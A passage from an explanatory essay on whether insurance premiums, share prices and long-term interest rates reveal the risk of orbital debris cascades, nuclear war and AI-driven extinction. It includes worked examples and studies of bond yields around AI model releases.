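*Space jam* (Gambrill, 2025) reports a law firm's estimate that only about 300 of the more than 10,000 satellites in orbit have insurance. Most operators of constellations (large fleets of small satellites in low orbit) bear their own losses. Suppose a company has 9,000 satellites worth $1 million each, and 1% of them fail each year for unrelated reasons. It will lose about 90 a year, give or take 10, so it can budget $90 million a year and launch spares. An insurer would charge more than $90 million to take over this predictable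 cost.

A company with a single satellite worth $250 million can't spread its risk this way. Such satellites mostly sit in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they stay above the same point on the Equator. They and Earth-observation satellites make up most of the insured fleet, so premiums come largely from satellites far above the most crowded orbits.

### What moved premiums

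The table combines estimates from the data firm Seradata and, for 2025, from the trade publication Altagrove.

| Year | Premiums | Claims | Claims as a share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $475 million | $425 million | 89% |
| 2023 | $557 million | $1.9 billion | 340% |
| 2024 | $580 million | $211 million | 36% |
| 2025 | $675 million | $510 million | 76% |

Space insurers' loss in 2023 was the worst in the market's history, according to Seradata's *Profitable 2024 for space insurers does not make up for dire 2023* (2025), which lists the main claims.

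| Satellites | Claim | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Four O3b mPower | $472 million | Electrical fault |
| ViaSat-3 Americas | $445 million | Main antenna didn't deploy properly |
| Inmarsat 6-F2 | $348 million | Power failure, possibly after a meteor strike |
| Two SARah radar satellites | $218 million | Antennas didn't deploy properly |
| SkyTerra-1 | $175 million | Fault affecting an antenna |
| EDRS-C | $60 million | Communications equipment failed |
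| Arcturus | $44 million | Fault in the solar panel drive |

Gallagher's *Space market update Q4 2025* (2026) puts claims for 2023 and 2024 at $1.5 billion, down from an earlier $1.9 billion, because some damaged satellites worked better than expected and insurers negotiated settlements. None of the large claims involved man-made debris. The meteor that may have hit the Inmarsat satellite would have been a natural object, and several underwriters doubted that the impact happened.

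Insurers nevertheless raised rates by 50% to 150%, according to Insurance Insider's *SpainSat loss jolts space insurance market after brief return to profit* (2026). Premiums followed insurers' own losses, as reinsurance premiums do after hurricanes. Those losses came from antennas and power systems, so the higher rates contain hardly any information about collision risk. Rates were falling at the start of 2023, even though the CRASH Clock had dropped below 100 days in 2020 and kept shrinking.

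The 2009 collision between the Iridium and Cosmos satellites had no visible lasting effect on premiums either. Kunstadter says that total premiums fell by more than half between 2012 and 2018 as insurers competed for business, and that rates rose again after losses in 2018 and 2019. Total premiums depend on how many satellites are insured and for how much, as well as on rates, so this doesn't rule out a brief rise in rates after the collision. But such a fall would be surprising if insurers had concluded in 2009 that low orbit was becoming dangerous.

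### One insurer leaves while others compete

Assure Space, an American insurer, stopped offering collision cover in low orbit at the beginning of 2020. "I can't charge them today what I perceive the real risk to be," its managing director, Richard Parker, told a conference that year, according to Werner (2020). He would still sell a policy that excluded collisions but expected few buyers. In 2021 he was confident that a major collision would happen within three years and make insurance nearly impossible to get, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Pull Back as Risks of Satellite and Space Debris Collisions Surge* (2021).

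No such collision followed, but that doesn't prove Parker misjudged the odds. His departure had little effect on the market because, as he admitted in June 2020, his customers could "go to any other insurer" (de Selding, *From a lonely outpost, underwriter Assure Space warns of satellite collision risk*). Operators take the cheapest acceptable offer, so the premium depends on the insurers who worry least, much as house prices in a boom depend on the least worried bidders. A pessimistic insurer can refuse to sell but can't easily push the premium up.

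Six years later, brokers were reporting growing competition. A Spanish military satellite, SpainSat NG-2, was lost in December 2025 with more than $400 million of insurance. Insurance Insider reported in March 2026 that the loss had pushed rates back up, but Gallagher's *Space insurance market update Q1 2026* (2026) called the effect on rates "muted". Neither publishes a rate index that would show which is right, and a broker has reason to tell clients that prices are falling. But in July Gallagher's *Space Insurance Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) still forecast falling rates for the second half of the year, so any increase was probably short-lived.

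Competition increased because 2025 was profitable even after the SpainSat loss, and several new insurers had entered the market. They wanted to cover launches and proven satellites already in orbit, and premiums would be scarce in 2026 because few large satellites were due for launch. Parker's refusal to cover collisions in low orbit is compatible with this competition, which was mainly for geostationary satellites. Lower rates for satellites at 36,000 kilometres don't imply that anyone thinks collisions at 550 kilometres have become less likely.

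The owner of SpainSat NG 2 blamed its loss on a particle a few millimetres across. The satellite was about 50,000 kilometres up at the time, according to *Indra Group writes off damaged SpainSat NG 2*, so a natural micrometeoroid is a more likely cause than debris. In *SpainSat NG 2, insured for $400M, likely a total loss*, Altagrove expects underwriters to look harder at the satellite's design, since an Inmarsat satellite had a similar failure. Investigators can rarely inspect a broken satellite, and if insurers can't tell a strike from an electrical fault, they will struggle to learn how often strikes happen.

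### How much of a premium could collisions explain?

We can estimate the yearly chance of a strike from past failures. Insurance Journal reported in 2021 that only 11 spacecraft had failed, partly or completely, because of suspected debris strikes in the previous ten years. About 4,700 satellites were working by then, three times as many as five years earlier. If about 2,000 were working in an average year of that decade, the total is 20,000 satellite-years:

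yearly chance of a damaging strike = 11 / 20,000 = 0.055%

The chance of a strike is about one in 1,800 a year. A typical satellite in low orbit needs $500,000 to $1 million of cover. For a satellite worth $1 million, the expected loss from strikes is about $550 a year, even if every strike destroys it. Insurers negotiate rates privately, so suppose the operator pays 1% of the satellite's value, or $10,000 a year.

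| Yearly chance of a strike | Expected loss on a $1 million satellite | Share of a $10,000 premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055% (the past record) | $550 | 5.5% |
| 0.11% (twice the record) | $1,100 | 11% |
| 0.55% (ten times the record) | $5,500 | 55% |

The result is similar for the whole market. If 300 insured satellites each face a 0.055% annual chance of a strike, and every strike destroys a satellite worth $250 million, insurers should expect to pay about $41 million a year, or 6% of 2025 premiums.

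The estimate could be too low, since orbits are more crowded now and some unexplained failures may have been strikes. It could also be too high, since many insured satellites are cheaper than $250 million and some strikes do only partial damage. But even a doubling of the collision risk would justify adding only $550 to a $10,000 premium. Insurers have recently raised premiums by 50% or more because of faulty antennas, so a correct charge for a growing collision risk would be almost impossible to see among such changes.

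Premiums also don't exactly match each satellite's risk. Kunstadter says that owners of reliable satellites pay more than the calculated failure rate would justify, while owners of untested ones pay less than experience suggests. This averaging could easily hide a small charge for collisions. The startup Arkisys has teamed up with the sensor maker Odin Space to offer separate insurance against debris strikes, using impact sensors on the spacecraft (*These 2 companies are teaming up to offer insurance for space debris*). If such policies became common, their price would measure the danger much more clearly than today's premiums, which cover all risks together.

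Parker forecast one major collision within three years. That would destroy at most two of the 4,700 satellites then working, a yearly risk of about 0.014% for each. Past strikes imply a higher risk. His fear makes sense only if he was thinking mostly of the debris a collision would leave behind.

### What a correct premium leaves out

Most of that later damage would fall on people who aren't party to the policy. Suppose a satellite worth $1 million has a 0.055% chance each year of being destroyed in a collision, and the fragments would destroy ten other satellites of the same value. The owner's expected loss is $550 a year, and everyone else's is $5,500. An insurer who covers only the owner's satellite should charge for the $550 alone.

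Debris also imposes costs without hitting anything. When a Starlink satellite dodges a fragment, it can end up too close to its neighbours, which then have to move as well. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes how avoiding one piece of Cosmos 1408, a satellite that Russia destroyed in a 2021 weapons test, can lead to 27 further manoeuvres. Each uses fuel and staff time, which ordinary satellite insurance doesn't cover.

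Yearly renewal also keeps the later danger out of premiums, because a cascade of collisions would take decades to make an orbit unusable. Insurers can raise their rates or leave the market as the danger approaches, but the satellites and fragments will remain in orbit.

A cascade would also break the assumption that satellites fail independently, which keeps insurance cheap. Suppose an insurer covers 100 satellites worth $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of failing during the year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $1 million in claims and has less than a one in 1,000 chance of paying more than $5 million. It might hold $5 million of capital, which adds $500,000 to premiums at the 10 points a year that shareholders wanted in the earlier reinsurance example. If instead there is a 1% chance that one cascade destroys all 100, the expected claims are still $1 million,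 but the insurer needs $100 million of capital, which adds $10 million to premiums.

Recamara calls a cascade a systemic risk that the market hasn't fully priced. This is probably right, but insurers have little reason to price it while so few low-orbit satellites are insured. Even if a cascade destroyed 300 typical insured satellites in low orbit, the claims would total at most $300 million, less than the Inmarsat claim. A few low-orbit satellites, such as the SARah pair, are worth far more. The uninsured constellations and their customers would bear most of the loss.

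Insurers couldn't cover those constellations in any case. *SpaceX's million-satellite license* (Sellers 2026) reports that the FCC has approved up to a million SpaceX satellites for data centres in orbit, while space insurers can cover well under $1 billion. At $1 million each, that would insure fewer than a thousand of them.

### Shares and securities filings

Unlike a yearly insurance premium, a satellite company's share price should fall today if investors expect its orbits to become unusable. SpaceX had to disclose its risks before selling shares to the public. Its *S-1/A* (2026), the draft prospectus, warns that more satellites raise the chance of collisions and that fragments could, in extreme cases, cause a cascade of them. It adds that a cyberattack could set off a cascade that makes SpaceX's licensed orbits unusable "for an extended period". The company states that it bears the full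 cost of lost satellites because it doesn't typically insure them.

Investors therefore had the information, but the prospectus gives no probability for any of these events. Companies list nearly every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that managers consider a cascade likely and no evidence of how buyers valued that risk.

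SpaceX's share price is hardly more informative. Starlink and the company's other connectivity services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while SpaceX as a whole lost $2.6 billion, so damage to its satellites would badly hurt its finances. But SpaceX also launches rockets and spends more on AI than on its other businesses combined, and investors' hopes for those businesses could easily hide a discount for debris. A test could compare the share prices of companies with satellites in low orbit and companies with geostationary satellites, but low-orbit networks are also taking customers from geostationary ones, which would distort the comparison. Nobody seems to have published a convincing test of this kind.

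### Charging for the use of an orbit

If premiums cover only the owner's risk, a regulator could charge separately for the risk to everyone else. Suppose that each year another satellite would earn its operator $100,000 but raise other operators' expected losses by $150,000. The operator would launch it, although the industry would be $50,000 a year worse off. A yearly fee of $150,000 would make the launch unprofitable.

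Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated such a fee in 2020, using a model that combines the economics of launches with the physics of debris. In their model, the best fee rises by 14% a year and reaches about $235,000 per satellite per year in 2040. They estimated the fee would raise the long-run value of the satellite industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion, because operators would lose fewer satellites and spend less on replacing them. The $235,000 is more than 400 times the $550 that strikes cost the owner in the earlier example. The figures are for different years and kinds of satellite, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap suggests that an accurate premium could still leave out nearly all of the cost.

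The forecast depends on how many satellites companies would launch without a fee, which has been hard to predict. The fee would also have to apply in every country that launches satellites, or operators would register wherever it was lowest. Compulsory liability insurance could serve a similar purpose, but a victim would have to show whose fragment did the damage, and there are no international rules for deciding who pays.

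Even without a fee, a large operator has some reason to be careful. SpaceX owns most of the working satellites in orbit, so much of the debris from a Starlink collision would threaten its own fleet. Its strict threshold for manoeuvres is consistent with that incentive. Small operators have much less at stake. By SpaceX's count, Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times to avoid a single Chinese satellite in the six months to May 2026, while other operators' satellites moved fewer than 20 times to avoid Starlink satellites, not counting moves under agreed arrangements.

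## Long-term interest rates and the risk of a global catastrophe

A collision cascade would ruin satellite companies, but insurers, courts and stock exchanges would survive and claims could still be paid. Those institutions might not survive a nuclear war, and they could not survive human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) assumes that investors place no value on payments that would arrive after everyone is dead. Under that assumption, an insurance policy that pays out in the event of extinction is worthless whether the yearly chance of extinction is 0.01% or 10%, so the probability implied by its price is zero in both cases.

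The exposure test fails too. Suppose two bonds mature on the same day and cost 90 and 80. If investors learn of a 10% chance that everyone will die before that day, the prices fall to 81 and 72. The second bond still costs eight-ninths as much as the first, so comparing their prices does not reveal the risk.

Shares in the companies that create a danger are also hard to interpret because they reflect hopes of profit as well as fear of catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, discuss this problem for firms that develop advanced AI, whose profits could be huge, though a government might seize them. Faster growth would also raise the interest rate that investors use to value future profits, so even good news could lower share prices. Chow and colleagues look instead at the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after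 inflation.

### Why people lend

Suppose someone can lend 100 today and get back 100 × (1 + *r*) next year, after inflation. She has three reasons to prefer the money now. She is impatient, she may be richer next year and need it less, and she may be dead. She will lend only if *r* makes up for all three:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *δ*

Here *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the expected growth in her spending, *θ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as she gets richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If the interest rate is lower than this, people spend instead of lending, so borrowers have to offer a higher one.

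With impatience of 1%, growth of 1% and *θ* equal to 1, the real rate is 2% when there is no risk of extinction. An inflation-linked bond that pays 100 in 30 years then costs 55.2. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate to about 3%. The chance that anyone is alive to collect the 100 is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so the bond's price falls by 26% to 40.8.

In principle, bond prices could reflect a slow-building risk decades ahead, and comparing bonds of different lengths could show when investors expect the danger. If investors think the chance of extinction is zero for ten years and 2% a year after that, the price of a ten-year bond doesn't change, but a 30-year bond loses a third of its value and its yield rises from 2% to 3.4%.

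### A disaster that people survive

The rare-disaster models described earlier reach the opposite conclusion about interest rates, because people in those models survive and need their savings. The two cases fit into one formula. A danger multiplies the price of a one-year safe bond by

1 + *p* × (*m* − 1)

where *p* is again the yearly chance of disaster and *m* the value of an extra dollar in the disaster, relative to a normal year. After extinction a dollar is worth nothing, so *m* is zero and the price falls. In a depression *m* is greater than 1, so people want to save more, the price rises and the interest rate drops.

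| Danger | One-year real rate | Price of a bond paying 100 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 55.2 |
| 1% yearly chance of extinction | 3.0% | 40.8 |
| 1% yearly chance of a disaster that doubles the value of a dollar | 1.0% | 74.4 |
| 1% yearly chance of a disaster that quadruples it | −1.0% | 134.0 |
| 1% chance of extinction and 1% chance of the doubling disaster | 2.0% | 55.2 |

The table assumes that disaster losses are permanent and that the government still pays its debts. In the last row the two fears cancel, so the bond costs the same as it would in a perfectly safe world.

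Fear of survivable disasters can have a very large effect on long bonds. *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing* (Lu and Stachurski, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which about 95% of the price of a fixed real payment due in 25 years is linked to disasters. A rise in long-term real yields could therefore mean that investors have become more afraid of extinction or less afraid of a depression.

### Korea and Cuba

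The Cold War is the obvious period to search for prices that responded to a global danger. The United States didn't issue inflation-linked bonds until 1997, so most of the evidence from that period comes from shares and commodities.

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 4%, from 224 to 214, and soon partly recovered. The United States had 369 usable atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had five, as Ferguson notes, so investors could still imagine a third world war fought mainly with conventional weapons. They expected another war to bring rearmament and inflation, as the last one had, and bought commodities.

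By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides had hydrogen bombs. President Kennedy spoke of 200 million dead, yet *The Economist* described the reaction in financial markets as "well short of panic". In *Armageddon and the stock market*, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) found a clear break in American share prices on 23 October, the day after Kennedy revealed the missiles on television, but shares had fallen further on single days earlier that year. They conclude that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war.

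Ferguson offers other explanations. The public didn't know that American bombers were on their highest alert short of war, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had nuclear weapons they could fire at an invading force. Governments controlled the gold price and restricted the movement of money abroad, so frightened investors had few places to go. He thinks the main reason was that nobody could calculate how such a war would affect a portfolio, so there was no point in hedging against it.

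The formula partly supports him. Selling a share for cash helps only if the cash will be worth more than the share after the war, or if the seller can enjoy spending it before then. Someone who expected to die within the week had little reason to sell, so a small fall in share prices is weak evidence that investors thought they were safe.

But some investors evidently did expect the country to survive. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, found that shares in US companies did worse during the crisis if the company had its headquarters in a place that officials and the public considered a more likely target. Surveys from the time also suggest that investors generally believed the country could recover from a nuclear war. Shares therefore passed the exposure test, though Finer's model implies that the market as a whole reacted too little. That implication depends on how well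 the model converts survey answers into a fair price.

A small market reaction can be the right response to a serious danger. Econlib (2017) warns against taking comfort from calm markets, because the world can't survive many small risks of this kind. If each of ten crises has a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, even though a 5% fall in share prices might be the correct response to each crisis.

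### Did fear of war reduce saving?

Extinction risk should raise interest rates by making people save less. Economists have tested the effect on saving separately, and people who expect to die young do seem to invest less in the future. Chow and colleagues report that in Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

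Evidence on nuclear war is thinner. Fear of such a war should have reduced saving if people expected to die, and increased it if they expected to survive in poverty. In a comparison of 19 mostly rich countries in the 1980s, Joel Slemrod found some sign that people saved less where they were more afraid. In a 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues say the American studies, including a 1990 survey of 431 people, found the reverse. This looks like a mistake, at least for the survey, because Bruce Russett and Slemrod titled their paper on it *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. If so, fear went with less saving there too, as it would if people expected to die. But these are correlations from small samples, and countries that feared war more differed in many other ways.

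### Interest rates and transformative AI

Chow and colleagues applied the relation to AI. They define transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Expecting either outcome should raise real rates, so rates should rise even if investors disagree about which is coming. With the values used above, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%.

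To check whether growth affects rates in practice, they compared professional economists' growth forecasts with real rates in many countries. Across their comparisons of changes over time, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a percentage point for each one-point rise in expected growth. At that ratio, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would raise the real rate from 2% to about 17%. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other influences usually matter much more.

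In early 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. The rates alone can't show which is right, because that depends on whether the market can be trusted.

The argument is much stronger for explosive growth than for extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. If investors expected a 10% chance of extinction within the next 30 years, the yearly chance would average 0.35%. The 30-year rate would rise by only 0.36 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in yields.

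The link with growth may also be weaker than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If growth consists largely of new products that people are eager to buy, an extra dollar may stay valuable even as they get richer, and they will keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility, but it does not change the effect of extinction risk on interest rates.

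### Bond yields when AI models come out

Andrews and Farboodi studied how American government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or extinction. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

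Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the yields in time, gave 8%. With 30 days on either side, neither test gave a significant result. The evidence is therefore suggestive. More than half of the releases came in 2025, when many of the windows overlapped.

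Splitting the releases by how forecasts changed makes the pattern clearer. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the expected arrival date of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved closer.

In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the second explanation implies a total fall of 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance at least that high, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds moved relative to each other at longer maturities.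 A change in the chance of extinction would have moved both by the same proportion, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Other economists think good news about AI can lower yields. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In the model, the gains go to people who own risky assets, and everyone else becomes more eager to hold safe bonds.

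Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that the cause is government debt. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which makes the debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower the yields on ordinary government bonds by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced it in. However, if this were the main reason, the cost of insuring American government debt against default should have moved around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found that it mostly didn't.

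Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed AI models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. None of the proposed explanations obviously predicts this difference.

### Who would bet on the end of the world?

Even an investor who is sure that long-term bonds are overpriced would have trouble profiting from that knowledge. Suppose she knows there is a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and a 30-year bond that pays 100 sells for 55.2 when that risk would justify a price of 40.8. If she sells the bond short and other investors come to agree with her, she gains up to 14.4. If they don't, she still owes 100 in 30 years unless extinction happens first, in which case she can't use her gains. She could benefit by spending the 55.2 before then, but the bond's lender will normally require her to leave the money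 as collateral.

Betting on a global catastrophe through long-term interest rates is harder than betting against subprime mortgages was, because the subprime investors got paid when the disaster came. Few fund managers can wait 30 years for a result. Chow and colleagues reply that rates will adjust even if households are short-sighted, as long as professional traders look ahead. But those traders gain only if other investors change their minds before the traders' clients lose patience.

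### Yields in late 2026

Long-term real yields in late 2026 are far below the 17% or 31% that explosive growth would imply. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates. PIMCO, a large bond investor, thinks market evidence points to AI lowering rates over the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth. PIMCO profits when bonds do well, so it isn't neutral.

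Federal Reserve officials also disagree about how AI affects the natural rate of interest, the level that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026). Christensen and Rudebusch also cite an argument by Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the natural rate down strongly. Analysts are thus mainly arguing about growth, saving and government budgets, and hardly anyone treats today's yields as a measure of extinction risk.

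It would be hard to infer the risk of a global catastrophe from long-term interest rates, because different conditions can produce the same yield. With impatience of 1% and *θ* equal to 1, a real yield of 2.5% is consistent with growth of 1.5% and no danger, with growth of 0.5% and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, or with growth of 0.5%, no danger and heavy government borrowing that adds a percentage point to yields.
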